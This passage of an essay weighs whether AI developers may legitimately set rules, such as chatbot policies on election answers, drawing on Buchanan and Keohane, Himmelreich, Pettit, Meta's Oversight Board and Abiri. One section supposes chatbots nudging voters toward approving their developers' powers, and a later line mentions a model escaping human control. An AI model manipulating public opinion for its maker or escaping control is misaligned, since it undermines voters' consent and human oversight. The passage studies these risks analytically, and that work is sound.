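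A harder problem is that public authorisation can also be very weak. A voter elects a legislator, who votes for a broad statute. An agency then writes rules under that statute, and an official interprets them. The voter's influence on the official may be nominal. If the official still counts as authorised, a developer might say that it is authorised too, because it obeys California's SB 53 and the legislature could have forbidden its business. But the official has a public task that the legislature defined and can take back, while SB 53 gives developers duties but no task of deciding for others.

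This position identifies what is missing but offers little help while Congress is deadlocked. People still need a way to tell a better developer from a worse one, and some decisions have no obvious public body to make them.

### Can openness and benefit stand in for democratic control?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane (2006) address a similar problem in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They ask what could give bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) a normative right to rule. If an institution has this right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

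Buchanan and Keohane begin with the benefits that only international institutions can provide, such as peaceful ways of settling trade disputes. No global democracy exists to authorise these institutions, and people disagree deeply about what justice requires of them. If supporters waited for a perfectly just or fully democratic institution, everyone would lose the benefits. Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose a less demanding standard, but it still requires much more than good results, and an AI developer would meet only parts of it.

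| What the standard requires | How a frontier developer compares |
|---|---|
| Democratic states continue to consent | Governments allow developers to operate, but have not agreed that they may make rules for the public |
| The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | A developer could meet this in its election rule |
| It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly improve on | Chatbots are useful, but voters can also use rivals, newspapers and official guides |
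| Its conduct broadly matches its stated aims and procedures | Developers vary, and outsiders often cannot check |
| Outsiders can obtain evidence, criticise the institution and contest the terms on which it is accountable | METR can criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic writes the risk thresholds |

The last and most original requirement is that outsiders have usable information and can also challenge who judges the institution and by what standard. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds evidence to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer can't know that the car is bad, but has good reason to assume so. By the same reasoning, a developer that persistently refused to release its tests of how its model answers election questions would create a presumption against itself, whatever the tests showed.

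Companies cannot easily borrow this standard, because it was a response to the absence of global democracy. A national legislature exists and can make rules for chatbots in its own elections. A developer's case is weaker still if its leaders have paid for campaigns against such rules. The standard also strongly presumes that democratic states must consent, and openness cannot replace that consent. Consent counts for less when refusing would cause serious harm, as it would for a poor country that stayed out of the WTO or a customer who has to accept a developer's terms to keep a job.

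The standard is better suited to worldwide decisions, such as how fast frontier AI should advance. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could earn a claim to make rules if democratic governments approved it and outsiders could challenge its tests. The current plan would fail the consent requirement because it includes no government oversight.

### Does the decision need the public's approval?

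In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because there is no demand for legitimation that wider participation would meet. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the call.

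To illustrate the objection about resources, suppose five developers each make 30 important changes a year and consult 1,000 people for two hours about each one. The consultations would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. People with children or two jobs would find it hardest to take part. A majority might also overlook other people's interests, for example by asking the chatbot to leave out small parties because long answers are annoying.

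*The Right to AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected. It lists loans, university admissions and recommendations of political content among the decisions that AI shapes. Taken literally, this principle runs into the problem of the petrol buyers. Under Abiri's narrower test, the public needs to write the rules only for systems with a real effect on what people can say and see, which opportunities they get, or how courts and agencies treat them. The election rule would meet that test, but a change to how a model formats a recipe would not.

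Erman and Furendal (2025) observe in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that where to draw the line also depends on what democracy is for. Someone who values democracy because it produces good decisions might leave the election rule to experts on misinformation, but someone who values it because citizens should have equal control over their common life has much more reason to object.

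Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions, and he does not conclude that companies should decide instead. His complaint about duplication therefore depends on those bodies having power over the matter. A separate citizens' panel may be wasteful if an election commission can already correct misleading chatbots. If the commission lacks that power, the natural remedy on his view is to strengthen it, which brings him close to those who insist on public authorisation.

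Some supporters of participation accept part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory AI, concedes that participation is a poor way to settle questions of value that democratic institutions and laws should decide. But in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as initially plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

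One reply is that a public body need not review every technical choice. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) suggests in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that deliberative bodies can avoid competing with parliament by working under a statute, for a limited time and purpose. He wants the public to decide whether AI belongs in a field such as child protection at all, a question that standards bodies seldom ask. For elections, citizens could decide once whether chatbots should compare candidates, and leave the format to others.

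### When a procedure reassures too much

A weak check can be worse than none, contrary to what several of these arguments assume, if three premises are true: people accept power more readily when it looks lawful and fair, a company can create that appearance without giving up control, and acceptance reduces the pressure for a law. People could then be worse off than they would be under an openly arbitrary company. Meta's Oversight Board is the best precedent for testing these premises.

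Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in October 2020. Its members have included judges, a former prime minister and a Nobel laureate. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can decline the board's policy recommendations.

Its most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May, but criticised the company for imposing an indefinite penalty, which its rules did not provide for, and gave it six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The board had checked the company's power, because Facebook had to explain itself and change the penalty. Yet Facebook had not fully answered nine of the board's 46 questions. Later that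 year, the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without publicly describing any prior review of their effects on human rights. The board could still overturn the removal of a post, but it could not stop Meta from rewriting the rules for everyone. Abiri cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's criticism that depending on Meta limited the board's independence, its access to data and the company's follow-through.

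The board's history strongly supports the premise that a company can adopt court-like procedures and still keep control. The evidence that such procedures win acceptance is more mixed. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users. But whether users agreed with a decision affected their view of its legitimacy more than who had made it, so an expert board will not easily get people to accept decisions they dislike.

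The claim about delayed laws has the least support. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, a major law on online platforms, two years after the board began work. The US Congress passed nothing comparable, but it had not before the board existed either. It is also unclear whether the White House Accord delayed any laws, because Trump already opposed federal legislation when the companies signed it.

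Karpf worries that embedded evaluators could provide false reassurance. He expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid staff to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He also compares their position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. That approval did harm because it was part of the reason investors put money into Enron. METR's reviews have so far been too critical of Anthropic to have that effect. A shorter, friendlier certificate from a standards body might be more dangerous, particularly if legislators treated it as a substitute for their own judgement.

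### Can a power to object also be a power to govern?

Pettit's work makes the division between limiting power and authorising it less clear. He compares citizens both to authors, who shape government through elections, and to editors, who can challenge its decisions. A newspaper editor who writes none of the articles still has some control over the paper if the writers must respond to corrections. Likewise, if voters could force a developer to reconsider its election rule, they would partly control the rule without having written it.

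In *Republicanism*, Pettit requires that decision-makers give reasons people can dispute, that everyone have a channel for raising objections, and that a suitable forum hear them properly. The power to object must also be secure. Pettit often uses the example of a slave with a kind master, who may never suffer interference but is still unfree because everything depends on the master's goodwill. Users who can appeal only while the developer chooses to hear appeals are in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

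Most of the checks on developers fail this test. Anthropic can end METR's access, and Meta's Oversight Board can't veto policy. A developer can't abolish the annual audit in Illinois, but the public can't use the audit to demand a change. Courts are much closer to what Pettit has in mind, although a voter would struggle to find a legal basis for challenging a chatbot's answers about housing policy.

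A secure right to object would normally need a statute. A legislature that passed one would also be allowing developers to draft rules of this kind, subject to challenge. Contestation would then contribute to authorisation, but with the legislature's help. Pettit does not treat contestation as a replacement for elections either.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposes co-governance, another arrangement between consultation and full public control. Ordinary people receive part of the authority to decide and work with officials to design and carry out policy. If election rules could not take effect without a citizens' panel approving them, the panel would do more than advise, but its claim to act for other voters would still depend on how it got that power. The panel would have a stronger claim if a legislature established it than if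 the developer invited it.

### One change to election answers, made four ways

The developer could publish its new election rule, its error tests and its reasons, but still make the decision alone. It could consult 1,000 voters and promise only to consider their views. It could adopt the rule quietly and rely on dissatisfied users to leave. Or the legislature could pass a statute that requires chatbots to treat every candidate on the ballot by the same criteria, with an independent election commission to enforce it.

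| | Only public bodies can authorise | Substitutes can be enough | Approval is often unnecessary | Weak checks can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Useful, but gives no right to decide | Helps if outsiders can check the tests and contest the rule | Often enough for a minor change | A risk if publication makes the matter look settled |
| Consulted | Advice, since the developer can ignore it | Better, but still lacks a democratic state's consent | Costly, and may duplicate public bodies | The greatest risk, because the rule seems to come from voters |
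| Left to the market | Limits the developer only where users leave | Weak, since nobody has to give reasons | Acceptable if voters have good alternatives | Little risk, because nobody claims public backing |
| Set by statute | Authorises the rule | Strong, if people can still challenge it | The right route if the matter needs a public rule | Safe only if the commission has real powers |

All four positions can support the statute, including the one that seems most hostile to democratising AI. They disagree most about consultation. Someone who accepts substitutes will think asking 1,000 voters is better than asking nobody. Someone worried about false reassurance may prefer a quiet change, because critics can see plainly that a company made it. That preference is hard to accept if the consultation reveals a real mistake. The developer could avoid much of this danger of false reassurance if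 it said in the announcement that it made the final decision and listed the voters' proposals it rejected.

Leaving the matter to the market looks worse here than for most products. A tenant can ask another chatbot, but the candidate with the housing plan cannot make other voters switch, and a voter who gets a polite refusal may not realise that the rule has changed.

The statute has its own weakness, because the legislators who write it are also candidates. A majority could set criteria that favour well-known parties, such as a rule that chatbots discuss only candidates above 10% in the polls. Authorisation therefore needs constraints too, including courts and an election commission that the governing party does not control. In the United States, judges might also strike down the statute for violating the constitutional protection of free speech.

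Even a fair statute would not settle every answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI systems to follow legal rules because, in a democracy, such rules ideally come from open and accountable institutions. It describes this as a lower bound that other approaches to alignment must supplement. Someone must also decide which law applies when the voter, the company and the servers are in different countries. And if the statute requires "the same criteria", the developer still has to decide whether a two-page plan deserves as much space as a slogan. The legislature would have authorised the developer to use judgement within limits, much as it authorises a trustee.

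### Can people authorise a system that shaped their opinions?

All of these judgements treat voters' opinions as independent of the developer, but its chatbot may have helped form them. In the persuasion experiments, a single conversation could move people's views of candidates by several points. The same technology could influence their views of AI companies.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether developers may set their own election rules, and 48% of voters would have said yes without chatbot influence. If 40% of all voters discuss the question with a chatbot, and a tenth of them switch from no to yes as a result, support rises to 52%. The companies would win permission partly through the power that voters were being asked to judge.

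The Knight Institute's essay on democratic regulation argues that AI systems may shape people so thoroughly that asking what the public wants becomes incoherent, or at least easy to subvert. It treats this as a deeper obstacle than weak agencies or political deadlock. Some standard models of accountability would not detect this problem. Grant and Keohane explain that a principal-agent model, which compares an official to an employee, takes the employer's preferences as given and measures whether the employee satisfied them. An agent could therefore meet this standard by changing its employer's wishes and then fulfilling them.

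Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) proposes that people's acceptance of a coercive power's justification does not count in its favour if that power produced the acceptance. The principle applies to chatbots only by analogy, because they usually persuade people without coercing them. It would also be too broad if it covered all influence. Schools, newspapers, parents and political parties all shape what citizens want, and public schools often teach children to value the state that runs them, so no government could have its citizens' consent if influence alone cancelled it.

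A more useful test is whether the developer controls the influence and whether people can escape it. Approval deserves more weight if voters have also heard from independent sources, know that the company has a stake in the answer, and can reverse their decision later. In the referendum, the law could bar developers from instructing their chatbots to argue for a yes vote and let researchers check a sample of conversations. Researchers could also compare voters who discussed the question with a chatbot to similar voters who did not. Competition between developers would help less than usual, since all of them might gain from a yes vote.

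Landemore's proposal to consult hundreds of millions of people through the companies' own chatbots is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the chatbots would ask the questions and summarise the answers. In the later stages of her proposal, citizens meet and can replace the draft. This would give them a chance to correct the problem, but only if they could read the original answers and hear evidence that did not come through the same models.

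AI systems cannot resolve this circularity by giving approval on people's behalf. *Public Constitutional AI* argues that legitimacy depends on a continuing exchange in which members of a community judge its laws and help to define what the community is, and that AI cannot take part in this as they do. The argument relies partly on the opacity and "calculative nature" of AI decisions, and that part is less convincing now that models can debate and revise a position. But an agent's prediction of how someone would vote is still not that person's consent, because the person might change their mind and has to live under the rule.

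### Abiri's three principles

Abiri offers three principles that could connect public authorship with the practical benefits of openness and appeal. He calls them integration, familiarity and contestation.

Integration means that important AI rules come from sources a political community already accepts, such as a legislature, an agency or an industry code supervised by a regulator. For the election rule, the commission could hold a hearing, adopt a code, publish its reasons and review the code after each national vote. Anyone could petition for a change, and the commission would have to respond.

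Familiarity means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand them and predict how they will work. The commission could keep one plain-language page on what chatbots will and won't do during a campaign, with a dated list of changes. Abiri warns that more documents can confuse people, so he prefers a few in a stable format.

Contestation means that people can get a credible review of a decision. If a chatbot misstated a candidate's housing plan, the candidate could complain, have someone outside the company review the complaint, and get the error corrected. Abiri asks for short, published deadlines, reasons for each outcome, and a public register that shows whether appeals have changed the rules. The reviewer also needs access to the relevant records, and the company must not be able to withdraw that access.

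Together, the principles would meet several of the objections. A public body would write the rule, and the developer would still do the technical work. People could see and challenge the rule, and Abiri's threshold would exempt minor decisions from the full process.

Abiri designed these principles to secure perceived legitimacy, which is their main limit. People may recognise a rule as rightful when it isn't, as the Chinese research on censorship suggests. Under the principles, each country would also use institutions that its public already recognises, which in an authoritarian state could mean the censors. Abiri's account of public authorship, with fair representation and open proceedings, would exclude many such cases, but it relies on democratic values that recognition alone does not supply. In a democracy where half the voters distrust the election commission, giving it control of the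 rule may only extend their distrust to chatbots.

Abiri accepts that a single worldwide rulebook would rarely win recognition, and suggests adding local rules to a common base. That could work for answers about elections, since a chatbot can follow one code in Kenya and another in France. But it can't work for a model's escape from human control, which would affect both countries regardless of their local rules.

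Contestation is also least useful for the most serious decisions. A candidate can get a correction before polling day if the reviewer works quickly, but an appeal can't undo a catastrophe that a release has already caused. For releases that could cause one, the public must be able to object beforehand, through a body that can refuse permission.
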